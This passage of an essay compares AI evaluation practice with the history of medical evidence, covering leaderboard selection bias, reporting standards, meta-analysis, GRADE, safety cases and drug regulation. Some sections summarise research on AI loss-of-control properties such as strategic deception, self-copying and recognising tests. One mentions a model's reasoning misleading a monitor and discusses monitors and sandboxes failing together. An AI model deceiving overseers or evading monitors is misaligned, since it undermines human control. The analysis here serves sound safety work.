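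where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The confidence intervals that Singh and colleagues report for a small model suggest a *σ* of about 11 points. A company that published the best of 27 identical versions would therefore gain about 22 points by luck alone.

In a test on the real site, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a 17-point gap that luck could easily produce. Four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. A model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, a difference users would hardly notice, but scores are so close together that such a lead can move a model up several places.

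When the versions really differ, the best one's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the best will beat the average by about 46 points. About 35 points of that gain (400/521) are real, and the other 11 would disappear if the site tested the chosen version again. These figures are more useful than the paper's own simulations, which it summarises inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

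Picking the best of many candidates is a normal part of product development. Drug companies do it with compounds, but they then have to test the chosen compound on new patients. The leaderboard could likewise discard the votes used to choose a version and score that version on new votes. Singh and colleagues instead recommend permanently publishing the score of every submitted version and limiting how many a company can test at once, for example to three. This would act like a trial register, since readers would see the 26 scores that the company did not choose.

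Frequent testing also let companies collect the questions that users asked their models and train on them. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 40% of all the site's data. The study covers the site up to April 2025, so it does not show whether companies can still do this.

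### What the public record leaves out

Most AI results appear in system cards and on company blogs, where readers cannot tell how many tests the developer ran but left out. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little explanation of why the developers had chosen particular benchmarks, or whether they had tried others. A result may be missing because the developer never ran the test, or because the model did badly on it.

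Readers often lack the details they would need to check the scores that are published. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 96.5% of these combinations, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The most common gaps were the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. For tests of agents, the record never included the plan for the test or the limits on it.

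Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. The team collected much of its data automatically, so a missing detail may exist in an article that its software did not read. A tester who left every setting at its default may not have thought to write them down. But developers reported less than outsiders under the same rules. In the 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details and developers supplied none.

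Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Tests are therefore rarely repeated by a second party. The figure does not mean that developers reported nearly all the results themselves, because in most cases the one party was probably an outsider, such as a leaderboard. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported a score on the same measure, 94 showed differences of more than 5%. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for the size of the test.

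Differences in setup can affect scores more than luck does, as GPT-5.4's very different scores with two scaffolds showed. Suppose a developer's model scores 95% on a benchmark with a setup adapted to it and 70% with the standard setup, while a rival's model scores 80% with the standard setup. A table that listed 95% and 80% would rank the developer's model first, even though the rival's model does better when both use the standard setup.

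Both of the first model's scores are correct. The higher one shows what the model can do with suitable help, and the lower one allows a comparison with other models. But a reader who sees only "95%" can't tell which kind of score it is.

### Proposed standards

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards to fill these gaps. The most detailed for safety evaluations is STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its criteria fall into six groups:

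- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what score would confirm or rule out the dangerous ability, and a sample question.
- **Test construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who or what grades the answers, and how often graders agree.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, which safeguards were switched on, and how testers drew out its best performance.
- **Model performance:** average or maximum scores, the number of runs and the margin of error.
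- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what result would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and who disagreed.

Details such as whether the safeguards were on during testing affect what a result means. Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 5% of dangerous questions. If the safeguards were on, the model may have refused the rest, and someone who bypasses them may get far more help. If they were off, the low score is much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

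STREAM judges only whether a report is clear and complete, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test if it described the test honestly. STREAM also leaves out uplift studies, which the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover. Trials of AI in medicine already have CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT that adds 14 items on matters such as the software version.

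*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format that covers all kinds of abilities. It is a separate project from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards*. Each card lists the languages tested, the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score, the safety results and any outside assessment. The researchers filled in cards for three models from public information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety results or outside assessment. An empty box makes such an omission obvious, whereas a reader of an ordinary report might miss it.

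Government bodies are writing guidance too. The US institute NIST published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It compares writing down the criteria in advance to pre-registration in science, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding request from a developer of software for that purpose. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, advises evaluators to define an evaluation's objectives before choosing or running any tests. Canada's contribution to the same network, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises them to disclose enough for others to understand and trust the results.

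There is little sign so far that developers follow any of these standards consistently. The examples in *EvalCards* and the six that accompany PREP-Eval came from the researchers who designed each standard. *Evaluation Cards* has gone further, with a public website that covers thousands of models and accepts corrections, but it collects what others have already published. It can show that a developer left out a detail but can't make the developer supply it. A leaderboard could refuse to list a score that came without the required details, much as a journal editor can refuse a paper.

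### Can anyone pre-register a test that takes an hour?

Carro and colleagues want evaluators to commit to a plan as well as report what they did. Under PREP-Eval, a team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan, and registers all of this before running the tests. It may change the plan later but must record and explain the change. The protocol is meant particularly for small teams that adapt an existing model to a new use, and planning may help them even if nobody else reads the result.

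Almost nobody seems to register AI benchmark tests. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to a pre-registration, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. Their data sources mostly don't collect such links, so they may have missed a few registrations. Some researchers who study people using AI do register their plans, as Active Site did for its laboratory trial.

Registration also proves less for a benchmark than for a drug trial. A developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the plan the next day, whereas nobody can secretly run a trial with thousands of patients before registering it. A digital timestamp shows that the plan has not changed since it was registered, but not that it was registered before anyone saw the results.

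The wording of a registration claim therefore matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, registered its methods and lists its departures from them, which is more than most studies in the field do. But it says the methods were registered before the manuscript was posted, and that alone would not rule out the researchers having written the plan after seeing some of the data.

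Researchers can try one model or setting after another until they get the result they want. One solution is to register a test of a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 the team registered the data, the configurations, the rules for excluding answers and a definition of which future models would count. They then ran the same plan on the six models that qualified after that date. They could not have seen the results before registering, because the models were not yet available.

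This works for outsiders but not for a model's developer, who has early versions months before anyone else. A better safeguard for developers might be to let a third party keep the questions and run the test once. The developer would have to agree beforehand that the third party could publish any score. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* also warns that registration does not guarantee construct validity, so a registered test can still measure the wrong thing.

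### When disclosure is dangerous

Publishing everything about a safety evaluation can cause harm. A report could help someone make a weapon if it explains which steps a model can help with and which prompts got it to help. Published questions can also contaminate the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report.

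The danger justifies less secrecy than a developer might claim. Sample questions and elicitation methods could help an attacker, but the number of questions, the model version, the margin of error and whether the safeguards were on would help little, if at all. A developer can therefore publish most of what STREAM asks for, even when the subject is biological weapons. But STREAM lets the developer decide what is too sensitive to publish, and the developer also has commercial reasons to withhold bad results. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker obscured evidence of heart risks for years.

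A third party that sees only the tests the developer chose to report can confirm that those scores are correct and still miss failures the developer left out. It needs a list of every relevant test the developer ran, including abandoned ones, and enough access to check that the list is complete.

The antidepressant trials show that even this is not enough if only the third party knows the results. The FDA had the results of all 74 studies, including the 36 that were negative or questionable, but doctors who relied on the journals saw only 51 studies, 48 of which appeared successful. An institute that reviews a model's dangerous abilities in private could leave the public equally misinformed, unless it is free to say that the developer's report omits an unfavourable result.

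## How is a whole body of evidence weighed?

Readers who find every trial of a treatment still have to work out what the trials show together. For most of the twentieth century they left this to experts, who read what they could and gave their opinions in textbooks and review articles. In 1992 American researchers checked how well the experts had judged heart attack treatments.

### Thirty-three trials of streptokinase

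Between 1959 and 1988 researchers ran 33 trials of streptokinase, the clot-dissolving drug in ISIS-2. Most were too small to give a clear answer. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Joseph Lau, Elliott Antman and colleagues (1992) combined them. In a meta-analysis, researchers first work out the treatment's effect within each trial, so that they only ever compare patients with others in the same trial. They then average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise trials. If trial *i* found an effect *dᵢ* with a standard error of *sᵢ*, the pooled effect is

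Σ(*dᵢ*/*sᵢ*²) / Σ(1/*sᵢ*²).

A cumulative meta-analysis repeats this calculation each time a new trial finishes. Suppose that in the first trial 15 of 100 patients on a drug die, compared with 20 of 100 without it. The benefit is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10.5, so the drug may do nothing. If every later trial has the same size and result, the margin shrinks to 4.7 points after five trials. The pooled result is then statistically significant, although none of the five trials was significant by itself.

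By 1973, eight trials of streptokinase had enrolled 2,432 patients. Their pooled odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.92. At that ratio, if 20% of patients die without the drug, about 16% die with it. The 25 later trials hardly changed the estimate.

The same team compared results like these with 30 years of expert advice in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations* (1992). Textbooks and reviews did not routinely recommend clot-dissolving drugs until the late 1980s. Many experts did recommend lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, as a precaution, although trials had not shown that it saved lives. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* concludes that, at least for heart attacks, the old system of reviews "simply did not work". According to *Accumulating Research*, a survey of cumulative meta-analyses,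 some patients were still entering trial control groups when a pooled analysis could already have shown that the treatment worked.

The 1973 date is probably too early, though. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, point out that testing the pooled result after every trial creates many chances for a false success. With a useless drug and ten trials of equal size, the chance of at least one is about 19%, not 5%. They set a stricter threshold while few patients had taken part, and allowed for disagreement between the trials. Streptokinase met this threshold in 1985. By this reckoning, the textbooks were a few years late rather than about fourteen.

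Boesen and Gluud also doubt that the trials belonged in one calculation. Some trials compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with heparin, another drug that acts on clots. The trials also counted deaths over different periods, from three weeks to six months. When Boesen and Gluud reanalysed only the trials with a placebo or an untreated group, the benefit was borderline significant only if they included GISSI, the large Italian trial. They work at the unit that devised their statistical method, and they had not registered a plan for using it, but their objection to mixing such different trials doesn't depend on the method.

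High standards leave fewer trials to pool. Boesen and Gluud cite an analysis of tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding during surgery. All 128 trials together looked conclusive, but the only two whose organisers had registered them and named the main outcome in advance were far from it.

### From ranks to grades

Reviewers therefore need rules for deciding which studies to trust. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, whose job was to decide which parts of a routine check-up did any good, published an early evidence hierarchy in 1979, with randomised trials at the top. The second group contained good cohort studies, which follow people who take a treatment and people who don't without assigning anyone, and case-control studies, which start from patients who already have a disease and look back. The third contained comparisons between different times or places, and the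 last contained the opinion of respected authorities. The task force also put dramatic results such as those of penicillin in the third group, even though doctors have rarely been surer that a treatment worked. This shows the weakness of ranking evidence by type of study alone.

Also in 1979, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised his profession for having no regularly updated summary of all the relevant trials in each specialty. Iain Chalmers and others founded the Cochrane Collaboration in 1993 to produce such summaries. Cochrane reviewers publish their question, search method and rules for including studies before they start, which makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit them. *Mapping the Cochrane evidence for decision making in health care* (El Dib and colleagues, 2007) examined 1,016 of these reviews. In 44% the treatment was likely to help, in 7% it was likely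 to harm, and in 49% the evidence supported neither conclusion.

The movement got its name from Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada. He first called his way of teaching "Scientific Medicine", but colleagues objected that this made their own practice sound unscientific, so he changed it to "evidence-based medicine". In a 1992 manifesto, Guyatt's working group told doctors that intuition, unsystematic experience and biological reasoning were not sufficient grounds for choosing a treatment.

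By 2000 medical organisations were using many incompatible scales for rating evidence, and Guyatt and others began work on a common one, called GRADE. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, such as cohort studies, starts at low. Reviewers then lower or raise the rating by one level, or sometimes two, for any of eight reasons.

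| Reason | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Family doctors could work out on which days Fibiger's hospital gave serum |
| Inconsistency | Down | Trials of one drug disagree widely and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | Down | A trial counts extra heartbeats when the question is survival |
| Imprecision | Down | Cobb's trial of the angina operation had 17 patients |
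| Publication bias | Down | Journals omitted or disguised most of the failed antidepressant trials |
| Large effect | Up | Patients who would almost certainly have died recovered on penicillin |
| Dose-response | Up | The longer premature babies received oxygen, the greater the risk to their eyes |
| Bias in the opposite direction | Up | The treated patients were sicker to begin with, yet more of them survived |

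Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, because the evidence that a drug relieves pain may be much better than the evidence that it is safe for the heart. They also keep the grade separate from the advice, so a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will probably die without it.

GRADE still depends on judgement, and two reviewers can disagree about whether a flaw should lower the certainty rating by one level or two. But they have to write down their reasons, so a reader can see where they disagree.

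### Hormones and the heart

Evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty in GRADE partly because of cases like hormone therapy. In 1991 Meir Stampfer and colleagues reported ten years of results from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed about 48,000 American nurses after menopause. Those taking oestrogen had a 44% lower rate of serious coronary heart disease than those who had never taken it. Other cohort studies found similar results, and oestrogen's ability to improve cholesterol levels provided a good biological explanation. Many doctors prescribed hormones to protect the heart.

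The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 women. Half took oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin, and half took a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years. Each year, there were 37 cases of coronary heart disease per 10,000 women on hormones, compared with 30 per 10,000 on placebo. The hormone group also had eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers per 10,000 women each year, but five fewer hip fractures.

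Women who took hormones in the cohorts tended to be richer and healthier and to see their doctors more often. Researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but not well enough. Using GRADE would have helped limit confidence in the results. Reviewers who use it usually raise the certainty of observational evidence for a large effect only if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and a 44% reduction is too small.

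Supporters of the cohorts replied that the trial had tested the wrong women. Participants were 63 on average, and many had gone through menopause more than a decade earlier, whereas nurses usually started hormones around menopause. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues pooled this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone. Among women less than ten years past menopause, heart disease was 24% less common on hormones, but the confidence interval ran from 50% less to 16% more. Among those at least 20 years past it, heart disease was 28% more common on hormones. These results suggest that timing matters, but the trials weren't designed to compare age groups. In November 2025 the FDA said it would remove its most prominent warnings about heart disease from these drugs, partly because of the timing argument.

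Age was only part of the explanation. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, following women from the moment they started hormones. The heart protection almost disappeared, and the results for the first two years even suggested possible harm. This approach got a much better answer from the same records because the original analysis had compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, which gave little weight to those who had a heart attack soon after starting.

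### What randomisation does not guarantee

The philosopher John Worrall argues in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) that randomisation doesn't make two groups alike. Patients differ in countless ways, so chance will almost certainly leave the groups different in some of them. With 20 unrelated traits, the chance that at least one differs significantly at the 5% level is 64%. The usual answer, as with the tolbutamide trial, is that the statistics already allow for such chance differences. But Worrall is right that researchers who notice an important imbalance shouldn't ignore it just because they assigned patients at random.

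Worrall also thinks that reverence for randomisation has led to avoidable deaths. In the 1970s and 1980s, American doctors began to treat newborns with failing lungs by passing their blood through a machine that added oxygen. They reported that the death rate fell from about 80% to 20%. Worrall considers this evidence strong enough to make later trials hard to justify. In a British trial published in 1996, 54 of 92 babies died with the usual care and 30 of 93 with the machine. The machine did save lives, but it lowered the death rate by 26 percentage points instead of 60. Part of the gap may be due to a different mix of illnesses. Without the trial, doctors would have been right that the machine worked but probably too optimistic about how well, and fewer of these babies would have died.

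In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that a trial estimates an average effect for the people who took part, and that randomisation doesn't show the effect will hold elsewhere. One of Cartwright's favourite examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in small classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, had to find thousands of extra teachers and rooms at once, and saw little improvement. To apply a result in a new place, people need to know what produced it, which they often can't learn from a trial.

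The best-known criticism of insisting on randomised trials is satirical. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and invited enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine to volunteer for one. Robert Yeh and colleagues ran the trial in 2018. Their 23 participants jumped from an aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody in either group was hurt.

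Few treatments are as obviously effective as parachutes. Michael Hayes and colleagues (2018) found 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had begun randomised trials of 22 of them, and only six of those 22 had shown a clear benefit.

### Grades for AI evidence

AI evaluation has no accepted ranking of evidence, and nobody routinely pools its results. Several researchers proposed scales in 2026, some of which resemble the Canadian ladder. *M-CARE* (2026), a format for reporting strange behaviour by AI models, has four levels of evidence, the lowest of which covers anecdotes and models' accounts of themselves. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) matches the wording of a scientific claim to the evidence for it. A researcher with only a plausible idea may write that AI "proposed" a mechanism, while a claim that a drug is ready for use needs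 proof of safety and outside validation. The levels depend on the field, since a mathematical proof that a trusted program has checked needs no repeat experiment.

Other proposals are closer to GRADE. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on 40 abilities and safeguards, and separately records how strong the evidence is for each rating. If a developer describes an excellent safeguard but offers no other evidence of it, the safeguard gets the top rating and the evidence is recorded as weak. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses one scale for whether a system works as its designers intended and another for whether it can be relied on in use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rejects a single ranking of evidence sources, because the best source for one claim can be a poor source for another. For example, one successful run proves that an agent can do a task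 but is almost no evidence of how often it fails.

These scales are where medicine's were before GRADE, when a grade meant little unless readers knew which system it came from. In *AgentStripes*, the label E1 can mean that someone has merely described a safeguard. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, E1 is the most direct kind of evidence.

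In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) went further and graded a body of 19 studies on eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself to other computers. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A single score of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative".

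None of the eight properties got the top grade. Six were "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, which had the most studies. The evidence on self-copying was "speculative" because the results of the two studies conflicted. These labels describe the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean that a property is unlikely, just as "low" in GRADE doesn't mean that a drug fails. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, because researchers can't responsibly let a model try to escape in the real world.

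The remaining property shows how fragile such grades can be. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes telling a test from real use, "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". The studies covered models up to mid-2025, but by the time the grade appeared in October 2026, developers were reporting in their system cards that newer models often recognised tests. The raters may have judged the old studies correctly, but a reader who applied the grade to current models would have been misled.

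### Evidence that expires

Pooling has the same problem. Streptokinase was essentially the same drug in 1959 and 1988, so each trial added to what doctors knew about it. AI tools change between studies. METR's first trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, and its later one estimated that ten of the same programmers took 18% less time. Weighting the two results in the usual way would give a slowdown of about 9%, with an interval from 5% faster to 25% slower. That figure describes neither the tools of early 2025 nor those that followed. A useful synthesis would have to estimate how the effect changes from one generation of models to the next, which would take many more AI studies than exist so far.

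The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to a systematic review. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced it to cover the abilities and risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It finds robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media and cyberattacks. For others, especially risks from future abilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It also lists gaps for researchers to fill, which medical textbooks of the 1970s seldom did.

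The report is still mainly a synthesis by experts. Unlike a Cochrane review, it has no protocol set in advance, and it doesn't grade its findings on a common scale. That is a reason for some caution, given how experts handled the heart attack trials and how far off they were in forecasting Active Site's laboratory trial. The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it includes none of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. An annual review would have been fast enough for streptokinase, but for AI, a short update after each major release might be more useful, even if less thorough.

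### Safety cases

Another way engineers combine evidence is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists its ingredients as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope, the conditions in which the argument holds.

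Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for programming and claims that the model won't seriously damage the company's systems. It could argue that the model isn't capable of such damage, or that safeguards would prevent it. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, a sealed-off computing environment fails to contain 10%, and the two fail independently, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the same trick defeats both, the figure could be 10%. The safety case therefore has to include an argument that the safeguards fail independently, which testing each one separately can't establish. The risk is real, since the model's own reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident.

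In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such arguments an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them. In November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that could support such an argument, including sealed-off environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

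*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to make a safety case for an AI system. An aircraft has a specification, and engineers can list the ways its parts may fail, but developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. If a company builds on someone else's model, an update to that model may change a system the company had already shown to be safe. Developers also often argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those either.

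A safety case can be no stronger than its weakest necessary step. If an argument needs four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the argument has an 81% chance of holding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues weighed the evidence and found that the test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about what the model could do in actual use.

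Engineers can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, and the format can make their assumptions look like analysis. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left many of the hazards unresolved.

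### What each can justify

The laboratory trial of novices illustrates the difference between a grade and a safety case. Suppose reviewers used GRADE to ask how much a leading model of late 2026 would help a beginner produce a virus. They would start the evidence from Active Site's trial at high certainty because the trial was randomised. They would then lower the rating by one or two levels because only nine people succeeded, and by another because the trial tested models from mid-2025, leaving low or very low certainty. Anyone could apply that judgement to any similar model, and developers would have reason not to cite the trial as proof of safety.

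But a developer could not decide whether to release a particular model from the grade alone. The decision also depends on how well the model's filters work, whether anyone can download it, and how much risk is acceptable. A safety case can bring these together. If the developer showed that the safeguards would stop nearly all beginners from getting dangerous answers, the safety case could justify release even if it remained unclear how much the model helps them. Restating in a diagram that the trial found no significant effect would not be enough.

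GRADE and safety cases would work best together, with a grade attached to each important piece of evidence in a safety case. Safety cases could also adopt GRADE's practice of looking for all the relevant studies before judging any of them, since a developer arguing for its own product has a strong incentive to stop at the favourable ones.

A case should also state what would overturn it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes this for AI systems that make judgements about people, such as job applicants. An institution would state the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence permits. If the evidence no longer supported the claim, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. It might, for example, reassess an applicant whom a faulty system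 had rejected.

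## Who must test, and who checks the tests?

A safety case restrains a company only if someone can reject it. Before 1938, nobody in the United States could reject a new medicine, and a company could legally sell one without testing it.

### Proof of safety

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections previously sold as a tablet or powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

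The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the remaining bottles. It could seize them only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called the medicine a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover the bottles.

The law did forbid false claims that a medicine could cure a disease, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how this requirement protected the maker of Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes that contained milk sugar and a plant called horsetail. Some patients took it instead of insulin. In court, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled for the maker because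 it found no intent to defraud.

Congress had been arguing over a replacement for this law since 1933, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. It passed one within a year of the elixir deaths, adding a section that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company had to send its evidence to the FDA and could start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

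### Proof of effect

The 1938 law did not specify which tests a company had to run, and many companies ran poor ones. Junod quotes the FDA's chief lawyer, William Goodrich, on what they typically submitted. A company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the high price of drugs. The companies blamed the cost of research, so the senators asked about it. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research ends in failure, but said the trouble was that the companies "market so many of their failures". Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961, but it met strong opposition.

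Then doctors discovered that thalidomide, a popular sleeping pill, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, had used powers the agency gained in 1938 to keep it off the American market. But the company that wanted to sell it had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying the drug was experimental. More than a dozen affected babies were born in the United States. Kelsey recalled that the long fight over new drug laws "suddenly melted away", and Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously in 1962.

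The 1962 law made companies prove that a new drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it, whereas before they could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object. Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug did help people sleep and the requirement would not have kept it off the market. The rules on telling patients that a drug was experimental, and on testing drugs in animals first, addressed what had gone wrong much more directly. The effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, and the disaster gave the bill the votes it needed.

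### What counts as proof

The law required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which it defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. It did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". The phrase was a last-minute compromise, and one account that Junod cites suggests the drug industry did not grasp its importance. A government lawyer who did remarked that it "gives us all kinds of power".

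The FDA also had to apply the new standard to about 4,000 drugs that it had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The products that the review's thirty expert panels judged ineffective included Panalba, a fixed combination of two antibiotics, one of which often caused rashes and liver problems. Its maker, Upjohn, earned $30 million a year from Panalba and its sister products, and went to court to keep them on sale.

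Upjohn argued that doctors knew Panalba worked. According to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the company pointed out that 23,000 physicians regularly prescribed the drug and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. It also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA found only three partly controlled studies among them, all with serious flaws.

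The court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own. It quoted Bradford Hill, who designed the streptomycin trial, as saying that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers". AI developers make Upjohn's argument when they cite a model's number of users as evidence that it is safe or useful.

Another part of the ruling let the FDA act quickly. Upjohn had wanted a full hearing, where it could cross-examine the experts. The court decided that the company was entitled to one only if it had controlled trials to present. The FDA had by then published rules on what such a trial must include. It would not accept uncontrolled studies as evidence of effectiveness, and it required positive results from at least two trials. Without the court's decision, the agency might have had to hold a hearing for every old drug it wanted to remove.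 By the end of 1971 it had turned down dozens of requests.

In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld this approach, although it found that the company had submitted enough evidence for a hearing. More than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations eventually left the market.

The dates support Junod on this point, although she was the FDA's own historian and her account naturally gives the agency a large role. Congress wrote the phrase in 1962, and the FDA and the courts took until 1973 to settle what companies had to do to satisfy it. The agency could also borrow an existing method, since researchers had been running randomised trials for 14 years when the law passed.

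### Testing before and after approval

Since 1963 an American company has also had to go to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. It submits the results of animal tests and a plan for the first study. Trials then usually proceed in phases:

- **Phase I** gives the drug to about 20 to 80 people, mainly to study side effects and doses.
- **Phase II** is the first controlled test of whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients. It often uses a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure.
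- **Phase III** compares benefits and risks in several hundred to several thousand patients.
- **Phase IV** consists of studies after the drug is on sale.

Even a large phase III trial can miss a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If ten million people then take it, it will cause about 1,000 cases. Doctors' reports can reveal a harm like this because liver failure is unusual, but they are much worse at revealing extra cases of a common illness, as the tolbutamide dispute showed.

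Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, went on sale in 1999. The next year, a trial in arthritis patients found more heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems in those taking Vioxx than in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. NEJM reports that Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group.

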